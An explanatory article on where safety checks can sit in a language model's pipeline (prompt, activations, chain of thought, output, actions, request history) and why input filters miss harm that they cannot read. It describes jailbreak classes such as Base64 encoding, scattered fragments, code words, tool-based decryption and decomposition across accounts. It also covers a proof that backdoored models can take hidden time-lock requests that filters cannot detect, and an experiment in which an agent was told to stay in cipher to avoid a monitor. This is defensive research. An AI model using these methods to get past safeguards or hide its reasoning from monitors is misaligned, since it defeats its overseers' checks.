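# Harmful requests that input filters cannot read: where in a language model's work oversight must sit

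## How a language model handles a request, and where a check can be placed

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models. A model that can help a student with chemistry homework may also be able to help someone make a weapon, so the companies put safeguards around their models. One common safeguard is an input classifier, a separate program or model that checks the user's message (the prompt) for harmful requests before the main model answers.

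An input classifier can only act on harm that it can read in the prompt. Some harmful requests look harmless at first, for example because they are written in a cipher or scattered in pieces through a long file, and become readable only when the main model decodes or reassembles them. Other harmful tasks are split into a series of requests that are each acceptable on their own. To catch these, a developer has to put checks at other points in the model's work or look at several requests together.

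### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant for tomorrow's weather in the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Software first splits the request into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. The model takes in this sequence and produces new tokens one at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it.

A language model turns input into output through many layers of arithmetic. Attention layers move information between token positions, while other layers process information at each position separately. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A text of n tokens has a d × n grid of activations at any one layer, where d is the length of each token's list (notation from Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

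Activations can carry information that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a simpler version of the weather question, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin". The word "Texas" never appeared, but the researchers found a group of internal patterns that corresponded to it. When they suppressed those patterns and switched on the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state on its way to the capital, though the researchers also found signs of a shortcut that ran alongside this two-step route. Their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

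Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes models that learn to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. For the weather question, the model might write that Dallas is in Texas, that the state capital is Austin, and that a forecast needs a live source.

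If the assistant is an agent, meaning a model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line, it next writes a tool call, which here is a short piece of text naming a weather service and a city. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its answer, which the user sees appear token by token.

### The places where a check can stand

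A developer can attach a check at each of these steps. The table uses "guarded model" for the model that the safeguards protect.

| Place | What the checker has in front of it | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's message and any attached text | Before the guarded model writes anything |
| Activations | The numbers that the guarded model computes for each token | While the guarded model processes the prompt, and again at every new token |
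| Chain of thought | The reasoning text | Before the answer or the tool call, if the check keeps pace |
| Output alone | The answer without the prompt | While the answer appears, or once it is complete |
| Output with prompt | The answer so far, together with the prompt | While the answer appears, or once it is complete |
| Action | The tool call and its result | Before the software executes the call, or afterwards |
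| History of requests | The current request beside earlier ones | Once enough requests have accumulated, sometimes after harmful answers have gone out |

In the weather example, how easily a checker could detect that a question is about Texas depends on where the checker is placed. The prompt doesn't contain the word "Texas", so a checker there would have to identify Dallas as a city in Texas. The chain of thought probably contains the word, and the tool call names Austin. If the final answer is "Sunny, with a high of 31 degrees", a checker that has only the answer cannot detect the link to Texas. An exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt, could at least work out the city. If the user asks about Dallas on Monday, Houston on Tuesday and El Paso on Wednesday, only a stateful monitor, which judges each request together with earlier ones, could clearly detect the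 interest in Texas.

Researchers divide this path in different ways. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, list six stages of defence: training, prompt screening, prompt rewriting, intervention inside the model, output revision, and screening of the finished exchange. Prompt rewriting and output revision change the text instead of screening it. The study covers single-prompt attacks on models with reasoning switched off, so it does not cover tool calls or a user's history.

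### Trained refusals and external checks

The guarded model can itself be a safeguard. In safety training, developers teach it to decline harmful requests, so a refusal comes from the same computation that would otherwise have produced the answer. An external check is a separate system, usually a second model or a small classifier, that can block an exchange regardless of what the guarded model does.

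Keeping the external check separate from the model's trained refusals helps protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts or prompting strategies that get a model to give help it should refuse. The check can still stop a jailbreak that defeats the trained refusals, provided that the two do not fail on the same prompts. For this reason, OpenAI trains GPT-5.6's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

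Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured what each layer added by running a random tenth of the prompts that paid testers had written to break Anthropic's safeguards against several versions of a system. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts. Safety training reduced this to about 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The prompts were designed to get around classifiers, often by changing what the question meant, which probably explains why even the model without safety training gave so few harmful answers.

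Trained refusals have improved since. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the newer model Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, refuses 59%. OpenAI still runs Astra with classifiers around it and checks for misuse offline. Anthropic similarly lists classifiers alongside safety training, access controls and offline monitoring in a post on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model.

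Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most of the harmful questions in a domain. The reason, according to Sharma and colleagues, is that a person without expertise who wants to carry out a complicated process needs detailed and reliable answers at many steps, and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Suppose such a process has ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because the strategy that works at the first step also works at the rest.

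The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. Its testers had information that an ordinary attacker lacks, including live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to fix the specific vulnerabilities they reported, but the institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

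### How researchers score attacks and checks

Studies usually score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful result. Some average over all attempts. Others allow N attempts at each harmful goal and count the goal as reached if any attempt works. The two methods can give very different scores. Luo and Han sent 100 undisguised harmful requests to Vicuna, an open model. With five attempts at each, 58% of the requests succeeded at least once. That share rose to 83% with 15 attempts, 94% with 36 and 98% with 80.

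The choice of prompts matters as much, and so does the judge (the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful). Sharma and colleagues ran a second test with a slightly newer model. Attacks on the safety-trained model without classifiers succeeded 86% of the time, against 14% in the test described above. But for the second test they had removed every prompt that failed against a model without safety training, and they used a different standard for success. Both numbers are valid, but because the tests differed, they don't show that the newer model was six times easier to break.

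Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published comparisons often fail in this way. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability that depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the test draws on, and what the attacker may do. Two rates are comparable if their underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability accurately. They liken comparing a rate from one attempt with a rate from fifty to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

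Two rates measure how well a check works. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful exchanges that the check flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags by mistake. Most checks give each exchange a number and flag the exchange if the number exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much alone. A check that flagged every exchange would have perfect recall, but it would also flag every harmless exchange.

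AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a check's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A check can have a high AUROC and still be useless. If it scores every harmful exchange above 99% of harmless ones but below the other 1%, its AUROC is 0.99. But a developer who can accept false flags on only 0.1% of harmless traffic must set the threshold above the score of every harmful exchange, so the check catches none of them.

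For this reason, developers often fix the false-positive rate first and then measure how much harm the check catches. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of most of their classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared attack success rates at that setting. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under set limits on two collections of mostly harmless prompts.

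### Why rare harm makes false alarms costly

When harmful exchanges are rare, even a check with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can produce mostly false flags. Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful, and a check catches 9 of those 10. The check also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, or about 1,000, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If the developer cuts the false-positive rate to 0.01%, about 100 false flags remain, and only about one flag in twelve is correct.

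Real rates of harm vary by subject. OpenAI estimated, from a simulation on past conversations, that about 86 in every million conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its policy on harassment. If a check caught 90% of those turns and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, about one in fourteen of its flags would be correct. Requests for help with weapons are presumably much rarer than harassment, and so closer to the first example.

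Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the share that a check refuses approximates its false-positive rate. The system that Sharma and colleagues first gave their testers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. Their improved version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or 3,800 refusals per million. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05%.

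Some developers deliberately accept more false alarms. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that fewer dangerous requests would get through. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

### Cost and delay

A developer could have a second model, as capable as the guarded one, examine every exchange, but Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the cost of the service. In their tests, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, costs over 10,000 times less than a check by a full language model, because the guarded model has already computed those activations. The two separate classifiers in Sharma and colleagues' improved system, one for prompts and one for outputs, were smaller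 than the guarded model but still added 23.7% to the cost of running it.

The usual solution is a cascade, in which a check that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more demanding check, which decides. A flag from the first check triggers the second rather than a refusal, so the first can have a high false-positive rate without annoying users. In Cunningham and colleagues' live trial, a probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Of every million exchanges, 55,000 were checked again and about 500 received a final flag. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this design adds roughly 1% to the computation required. According to SC Media, Claude Fable 5 also has a first stage that screens activations and a second that makes the final decision.

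A cascade has a weak point because the check that uses more compute never runs on anything the first check passes. The choice of first check therefore matters a great deal for harm that is hard to read.

The need to avoid delay rules out other designs. Users expect an answer to start at once and to appear as the model writes it, so a check that waits for the complete answer either delays it or finishes after the user has seen it. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier updates its score at every token and cuts the answer off when the score crosses the threshold. Even a short lag can make such a check ineffective. During their tests, a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one tester's report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the fault. In high-risk subjects, GPT-5.6 Sol's system instead pauses the answer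 when a classifier on the activations raises an alarm, and a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue.

Monitoring agents takes more compute, and false alarms are more disruptive. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the company monitors all the model's work with tools, "with significant compute cost". A false alarm interrupts a job that may have been running for hours. In ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a program calls Astra directly, the task stops.

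## What it means for harm to be missing from the input

The question "What is the capital of Texas?" can reach a language model in many forms. In Base64, a standard encoding that turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols, it becomes V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBUZXhhcz8=. A user could also cut the question into three strings ("What is the cap", "ital of Te" and "xas?"), place them in different parts of a program and ask the model to join them. The word "Texas" appears in neither prompt, but anyone who decodes the first or joins the strings in the second recovers the whole question.

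Suppose a user wants to know whether Austin lies farther north than Sacramento. The user asks for Austin's latitude in one conversation and Sacramento's in another, then compares the two numbers on paper. No amount of analysis of either message would reveal the comparison, because the user never sent it.

If these questions were harmful, an input classifier might miss all of them, but the developer would need different remedies. Three questions help to tell such cases apart:

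- Is the information in the prompt?
- Who assembles it?
- Where does it first exist in readable form?

### Information that a reader cannot use

Whether a prompt contains a piece of information depends on how "information" is defined. In Shannon's information theory, the standard mathematical treatment, an encrypted message can carry as much information as its plain text, since a reader with unlimited computing power could recover one from the other. Real readers have limited computing power, so Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure the information in a message relative to the methods a particular reader has available.

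Let X be the message, Y the fact that the reader wants to predict, and V the set of prediction methods that the reader can use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error that any of these methods achieves with the message, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest without it. (The error measure is log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily.) The usable information is the improvement:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

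Suppose half of a set of Base64 messages ask about capital cities and half ask about rivers, and a reader has to sort them by topic. Before opening a message, the reader has one bit of uncertainty about its topic. The message holds one bit of usable information for a reader that can decode Base64, and zero bits for a reader that can't decode it and finds no other clue. If someone else decodes the message first, the reader that can't decode it also gets the full bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't increase the Shannon information that a message carries about its topic.

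In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply similar reasoning to rules about what a model may write. If a text breaks the rules, so does any transformed version that the recipient can convert back to the original.

The computational gap is the difference between what the guarded model can work out and what the checker can. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure such a gap for messages that a model might hide in its own reasoning. The method compares how much a message helps a receiver that can decode it with how much it helps a trusted reader that cannot. The same comparison works for an encoded prompt, with the guarded model as the receiver and the checker as the other reader. Suppose both would sort the messages about capitals and rivers with 50% accuracy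 by guessing, and the encoded text raises the model's accuracy to 95% and the checker's to 60%. The model gains 45 points and the checker gains 10, so the gap is 35 points. A better checker would narrow the gap without any change to the prompt.

### Five classes of request

An encoded request contains the whole question in another notation, which the guarded model must decode. Whether this works depends on the model. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, sent 32 harmful requests in Base64 to two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller one, gave unclear replies to 91% of them, apparently because it could not read them. GPT-4 gave no unclear replies. It refused 66% and answered 34%, compared with only 3% answered when the same requests were in plain English. The researchers attribute this to safety training generalizing less widely than capability, so that a model can learn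 to follow requests in forms it never learned to refuse.

It is harder to say where a decoded request first becomes readable. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku four words whose first letters spelled the name of a weapon, and asked it to join the letters and explain how to make the weapon. The model wrote the word, began to explain, and started to refuse only in the next sentence. Their analysis indicates that the model worked out the letters separately and never combined them internally, so the word first appeared in the output. Even then, the internal patterns that represent a request to make the weapon stayed mostly inactive until the model restated the request in its own words. When the researchers activated one of those patterns at the word, the model could refuse immediately. A model that writes out its decoding step by step would instead produce the readable text in its chain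 of thought.

A reconstruction attack splits a request into pieces and scatters them through one prompt, as with the three strings above. A checker that reads the whole prompt still has to identify which pieces belong together, perhaps among thousands of lines of ordinary code. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often become detectable once the model begins to respond, because the model tends to reassemble the pieces in its answer.

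A user can also make one word, or a variable in a program, stand for another. If "the ranch" means Texas and "the kitchen" means the capital, then "Where is the kitchen of the ranch?" asks for Austin. The prompt contains the information needed to understand the question as long as it also contains the key. The model may never write the plain words, since it can reason and answer in the code. In Anthropic's tests, attackers got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which is a form of output obfuscation. A checker that has only the answer doesn't have the key to decode it.

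Sometimes the guarded model cannot decode the text itself but can use a tool to do it. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs, can carry out transformations that a model would get wrong unaided. The prompt supplies the encrypted text and the key, the model writes a tool call, and the plain text first appears in the tool's result. A time-lock puzzle makes decryption require a set amount of computation, more than a fast filter can perform. Encrypted text can also come from outside the prompt, such as from a web page that an agent opens, in which case it arrives after the prompt has passed the input classifier.

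In a decomposition attack, the attacker asks for the parts of a task separately and combines the answers. Real attackers have used this method. Glukhov and colleagues compare it to a mosaic. An attacker who knows the structure S of a forbidden text w can ask for permitted pieces e₁, …, eₙ in separate conversations and build w = S({e₁, …, eₙ}). The attack helps only if the pieces supply something the attacker lacks. For example, someone who obtained a forbidden text from a model one letter at a time would need to know the text already.

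Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, build this requirement into their definition. A task qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The service refuses a direct request for it.
- The attacker's own model cannot complete it without the service.
- The attacker's model can split it into two or more requests that a filter should allow when it judges each alone.

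Each task requires a set of parts. Each answer provides only some of them, but together the answers provide them all. In the latitude example, there are two parts, and each conversation provides one.

For agents, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) adds the more specific condition that no single subtask may contain both a capability and the specific values that make it harmful. As a harmless parallel, a user could ask for a program that prints name badges from any list and, in a separate request, for a list of wedding guests, without mentioning badges for the wedding in either request.

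*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that the attacker does not need to jailbreak the guarded model, because each request is acceptable on its own. Another model may assemble the answers. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful part to a weak model that does not refuse it.

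| Class | Is the information in the prompt? | Who assembles it? | Where does it first exist in readable form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded request | Yes, in another notation | The guarded model | In its activations, chain of thought or answer, depending on how it decodes |
| Reconstruction attack | Yes, in pieces | The guarded model | Often in the chain of thought or answer, as the model joins the pieces |
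| Code words or variables | Yes, if the key is there too | The guarded model | Possibly only in its activations, if it keeps to the code |
| Text that a tool decrypts | Yes, as encrypted text with its key, unless the tool fetches it from elsewhere | A tool that the guarded model calls | In the tool's result |
| Decomposition attack | No, each prompt contains only a part | The attacker, outside the guarded model | In the attacker's notes or in another model |

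A decomposition attack splits a harmful task across several requests. No single request contains the whole task, so a checker cannot find it by decoding individual requests or reading them more carefully. In the other four classes, the harmful content is present but hard to read, so a checker with more skill, more time or the right key can find it.

Decomposition and reconstruction can look alike because both split something into pieces, but they differ in who joins the pieces. If a user sends the three strings about Texas in successive messages of one conversation, the model receives the earlier messages along with the latest one and can join them. The content is present in the conversation, though not in any single message. The strings would be useless in three separate conversations, because "ital of Te" gets no helpful answer on its own. A decomposition attack needs parts that each make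 sense as a separate question.

### Hard cases

We can classify a difficult case by imagining a reader who decodes everything, joins every fragment, follows every clue and rewrites the prompt as a plain request. The prompt contains hidden harmful content if the developer's rules would forbid that request.

A student pastes a line of cipher from a homework sheet and asks for the solution, which is a sentence about the weather. The prompt is harmless, but an input classifier that cannot decode the line has the same difficulty with it as with an attack. Developers still have to decide how to handle such prompts. Cunningham and colleagues mention that they train input classifiers to block ciphers, and the more broadly a classifier applies that rule, the more students' requests it will block.

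Riddles are less clear. "Which city governs the state that joined the Union in 1845 after nine years as a republic?" contains no key that links these words to Texas. The plain version is still the question about the capital of Texas, so a riddle belongs with code words, except that the reader has to supply the key from general knowledge. Leaving out "Austin" isn't what makes the riddle encoded, because the plain question leaves it out too and isn't encoded. The test concerns what the user is asking for, which a checker can establish without knowing the answer.

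Some questions are harmful only because of the asker's purpose. "How can I open my garden shed if I have lost the key?" may come from the shed's owner or from a thief. Its plain version is the same sentence, so by this test nothing is hidden in the prompt.

### Content and intent

The thief's intent is a fact about a person. Harmful content is a property of a text and its meaning, and a model can represent it. Lindsey and colleagues found internal patterns in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to particular dangers. These feed into patterns that respond to many kinds of harmful request, and those lead the model to refuse.

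A model can also estimate intent from clues, such as the user mentioning that the shed's owner is away until Sunday. But if the owner and the thief send identical text in identical circumstances, the model has the same input both times, and no check on its activations can tell the two people apart. Sun and colleagues make this point about decomposition. A service computes activations, draft answers and classifier scores from the requests it receives, so it cannot use them to determine whether somebody outside the service is combining the answers. That requires independent evidence, such as a reliable link between accounts or a record of what the user did with the answers.

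Harmful content can also come from someone with no harmful intent. If a prankster had put a forbidden request into the homework cipher, the student would send it without knowing. The developer would want the model to refuse, but would be wrong to ban the student.

Decomposition involves both content and intent. The combined result may be something any developer would forbid, but it exists only outside the guarded model, and other people send the same individual requests for ordinary reasons. In practice, the timing of an attacker's requests or their similarity to one another may still give statistical hints. Sun and colleagues let the defender in their analysis use all such hints.

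### What indirection costs the attacker

Hiding a request can make the answer worse, because the guarded model has to decode or reassemble the question, and sometimes disguise its answer, while solving the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss for two attacks that scattered a request over one prompt and disguised the answer, using GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly when they were asked plainly, 49% under the first attack and 32.3% under the second. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and little of it under the second.

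This spread matters because attackers can try several methods and keep the one that least reduces the model's ability. A large average loss therefore gives a developer little protection. Cunningham and colleagues infer that attackers can probably find new methods that preserve more of that ability.

More capable models may also lose less under the same attack, although early evidence suggested otherwise. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 91%, and that larger versions of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 did no better than smaller ones. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on a range of Claude models, using harmless questions from five benchmarks. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers. For each one the researchers kept the best result from ten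 ways of asking, as a determined attacker would. The average loss fell from 33.1% of the normal score for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. The results on GPQA Diamond show the trend:

| Model | Correct, plain questions | Correct, average over 28 jailbreaks | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
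| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

Opus 4.6 at its highest effort did better under attack than Opus 4.5 did on the plain questions. Better decoding seems to explain much of this. In a review of transcripts from three of the models, decoding success correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

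Some of the performance loss remains on longer problems. On a benchmark for planning DNA cloning experiments, Opus 4.6's score fell from 97% to 73%. In a preliminary test of an agent doing biology tasks, nine of the jailbreaks reduced the score by an average of 40%. By default, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could have read. So the researchers told it to stay in cipher throughout, and it only partly complied.

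The study covers one family of models, and most of its jailbreaks do not get past the classifiers that Anthropic uses. But Zhu and colleagues seem right to advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable when they argue that it is safe.

A more capable guarded model can also read prompts that its predecessors could not, which widens the computational gap unless the checker improves too. Wei and colleagues concluded in 2023 that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it. But smaller checkers are cheaper to run, which gives developers a reason to use them.

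## Checking the prompt: a proof of its limits and a record of its use

An input classifier runs before the model it guards, so it can stop a harmful request with little computation. It is also easy to update. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that a developer who learns of a new jailbreak can filter out the prompts that use it without retraining the model.

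In 2025, a group that included several cryptographers proved that, under certain conditions, developers cannot close the computational gap by gradually improving these classifiers. If the classifier is much faster than the model, there can be harmful prompts that the classifier cannot distinguish from innocent ones. But the proof relies on a model built for the purpose. In Anthropic's tests, an input classifier stopped most of the attacks that had defeated a real model's trained refusals.

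### The theorem and its premises

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study prompt filters, which accept or reject each prompt before the model receives it. A developer may train the filter on any data, including the model's answers to test prompts, but the filter has no access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model computes. Their theorem has four main premises.

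One assumption is that the filter is much faster than the model. Let t be the number of computing steps the model can take per token. The theorem covers filters that take fewer than roughly t^ε steps, for a fixed ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2, for example, and the model could take a million steps per token, the theorem would cover filters that take fewer than roughly a thousand. The limit applies to sequential steps, so a filter cannot get around it by running many processors in parallel. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) make this point in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, one of the theorem's authors.

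Innocent prompts must also vary widely. Ball and colleagues represent honest users by a language model, G, that writes harmless prompts, and they require the filter to accept nearly all of them, since otherwise a filter could succeed by rejecting everything. G must have high entropy, meaning that its prompts are spread over a very large number of possibilities. If users could send only twenty fixed questions, a filter could compare each prompt with the list, and the theorem would not apply. This premise is easy to accept for a general chatbot.

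The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that anyone can solve after a set amount of computation, but not much sooner.

Finally, the model is specially constructed. Ball and colleagues start with an ordinary model, M, that would answer some harmful prompts, and build a second model, M′, around it. M′ behaves like M on almost all innocent prompts, but it also has a hidden mode in which it finds and follows an instruction concealed in a prompt.

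Given these premises, an attacker can quickly generate prompts that make M′ behave as M would if asked the harmful question openly. No filter that runs within the time limit can tell these prompts from innocent ones appreciably better than guessing, so a filter that accepts the innocent prompts must also accept most of the harmful ones.

### A small time-lock puzzle

Take the number 77, and after every multiplication divide by 77 and keep only the remainder. Start from 2 and square five times:

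2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4

For example, 16 squared is 256, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 77. The solution to the puzzle is the last number, 4. Someone who is given only the starting number, the divisor 77 and the instruction to square five times has to do the squarings in order, because each one uses the result of the one before.

The puzzle's maker chose 77 by multiplying two primes, 7 and 11, and can use them to take a shortcut. Squaring 2 five times gives 2^(2^5), or 2^32. When successive powers of 2 are divided by 7, the remainders repeat every 6 steps, and when they are divided by 11, the remainders repeat every 10. The remainders for 77 therefore repeat every 30 steps, since 30 is the smallest number that both 6 and 10 divide. So 2^32 leaves the same remainder as 2^2, which is 4, and the maker can find it with one squaring instead of five.

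The maker saves more work as the puzzle gets longer. For a thousand squarings, the exponent is 2^1000, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 30. The maker only has to compute 2^16, which gives 9. Finding the remainder and the answer takes fewer than twenty multiplications, while everyone else needs a thousand.

In general, a puzzle consists of a number n = p × q, where p and q are primes, a starting number r, and a number of squarings t. Its solution is

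f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder on division by n. Ball and colleagues shorten the exponent by dividing it by (p − 1)(q − 1). For 77 this is 60, which works as well as 30 but only helps once the exponent is larger than 60.

The number 77 is too small to protect a message, because anyone can factor it and the remainders start to repeat at the fifth squaring. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody knows a practical way to factor their product. To hide a message, the maker encrypts it with a key based on the puzzle's solution and sends it with the puzzle. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and decrypt the message, but a filter that must decide much sooner cannot.

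Three cryptographers proposed this design in 1996. It assumes that repeated squaring has no shortcut for people who don't know the factors. Nobody has proved this, but decades of use in cryptography support it. A large quantum computer would break the puzzle. Newer designs may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues left open whether their 2025 proof works with every such design.

### How the proof hides a request in ordinary text

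A puzzle pasted into a prompt would look like a long random number, and a filter could reject it for that reason. The proof therefore needs a way to hide the puzzle in text that looks normal.

The proof relies on the randomness in how language models write. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token and uses random bits to choose one. Suppose a person chooses among four greetings by tossing two coins. Anyone with the list of greetings can work out the tosses from the greeting. If the person uses two bits of an encrypted message instead, the greeting carries those two bits and looks no different from any other greeting.

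In the proof, the attacker runs G with the puzzle and the encrypted request as its random bits, which produces a prompt that an honest user might have sent. M′ contains a copy of G, so it can recover the bits from the prompt, solve the puzzle and answer the hidden request. If an honest user wrote the prompt, the bits almost never decode to a harmful request, and M′ answers the prompt normally.

Two details make this harder than in the greetings example. First, if a token has a probability of 3/4, three of the four possible results of two coin tosses lead to it, so the token doesn't reveal which one occurred. Ball and colleagues carry the leftover randomness forward to the next token, so that the whole text determines every bit. Second, n is a product of two primes, so it isn't truly random. The attacker therefore hides a scrambled and shortened version of n, and M′ tries each value of n that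 fits.

A filter that could recognize such prompts would in effect be telling puzzles apart from random bits, because nothing else distinguishes the attacker's prompts from honest ones. The assumption about time-lock puzzles rules out doing this so long before anyone could open the puzzle.

### Shared keys and filters that rewrite prompts

Ball and colleagues prove two more versions in which the attacker has help from the model. In one, the attacker and M′ share a secret key, and the attacker encrypts the request with it instead of using a puzzle. In the other, the attacker encrypts the request with M′'s public key, which everyone can read, including the filter, and M′ decrypts it with a private key that only M′ holds.

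These versions rule out a much stronger class of filters, namely all those that run in polynomial time, the usual standard in computer science for a feasible computation, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. They also need weaker assumptions. The secret-key version requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the public-key version requires secure public-key encryption. Hiding a single request requires no assumption if the secret key is as long as the request.

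These results apply only if someone builds the model to cooperate with attackers, so they are more relevant to sabotage than to jailbreaks. In the time-lock version, M′ still has its hidden mode, but any user can trigger it without knowing a secret.

A filter could also rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, and changing even a few words would corrupt the bits that M′ recovers. Ball and colleagues address this with a theorem based on watermarks. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that someone can plant in a model's text and later detect with a secret key. In the theorem, the attacker plants one in an innocent-looking prompt, and M′ gives a harmful answer whenever it detects the pattern. If the watermark survives a certain class of edits, a filter limited to those edits cannot remove it.

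This result is narrower than the main theorem. The attacker and M′ must share a key, and the watermark only triggers M′ and doesn't carry the question to be answered. No known watermark survives every possible edit, so a filter that thoroughly paraphrased each prompt might well remove the watermark, but it would risk changing what honest users had asked.

### Does safety have to come from inside the model?

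Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. A revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that filtering requires about as much computation as the model itself, and access to the model's weights and architecture.

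The proof shows only that no prompt filter much faster than the models it guards can come with a guarantee that holds for every possible model. As Marinov and Fitzgerald note, the theorem constructs a malicious replacement for an honest model. It does not show that an attacker can break any particular model that a company already offers. The Quanta Magazine headline saying that AI protections "will always have holes" goes further than the theorem.

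One objection is that nobody would build a model like M′. The 2026 paper replies that a regulator or other outsider who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough. The 2025 paper cites a precedent from Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that handle cryptocurrency. A flaw in these contracts once looked like a theoretical curiosity, but in 2016 an attacker used it to steal over $60 million.

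The argument about outsiders is convincing for an auditor who distrusts the developer. A company that screens prompts for its own model is in a better position, because it has good reason to believe it didn't build in a mode for opening hidden puzzles.

However, ordinary models have something similar by accident, because they follow instructions to decode text. Inspired by the theorem, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues disguised harmful requests with a simple cipher that the models could decode, and got forbidden answers from several commercial models, including Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. "We didn't really use any actual cryptography," Fairoze told Quanta Magazine.

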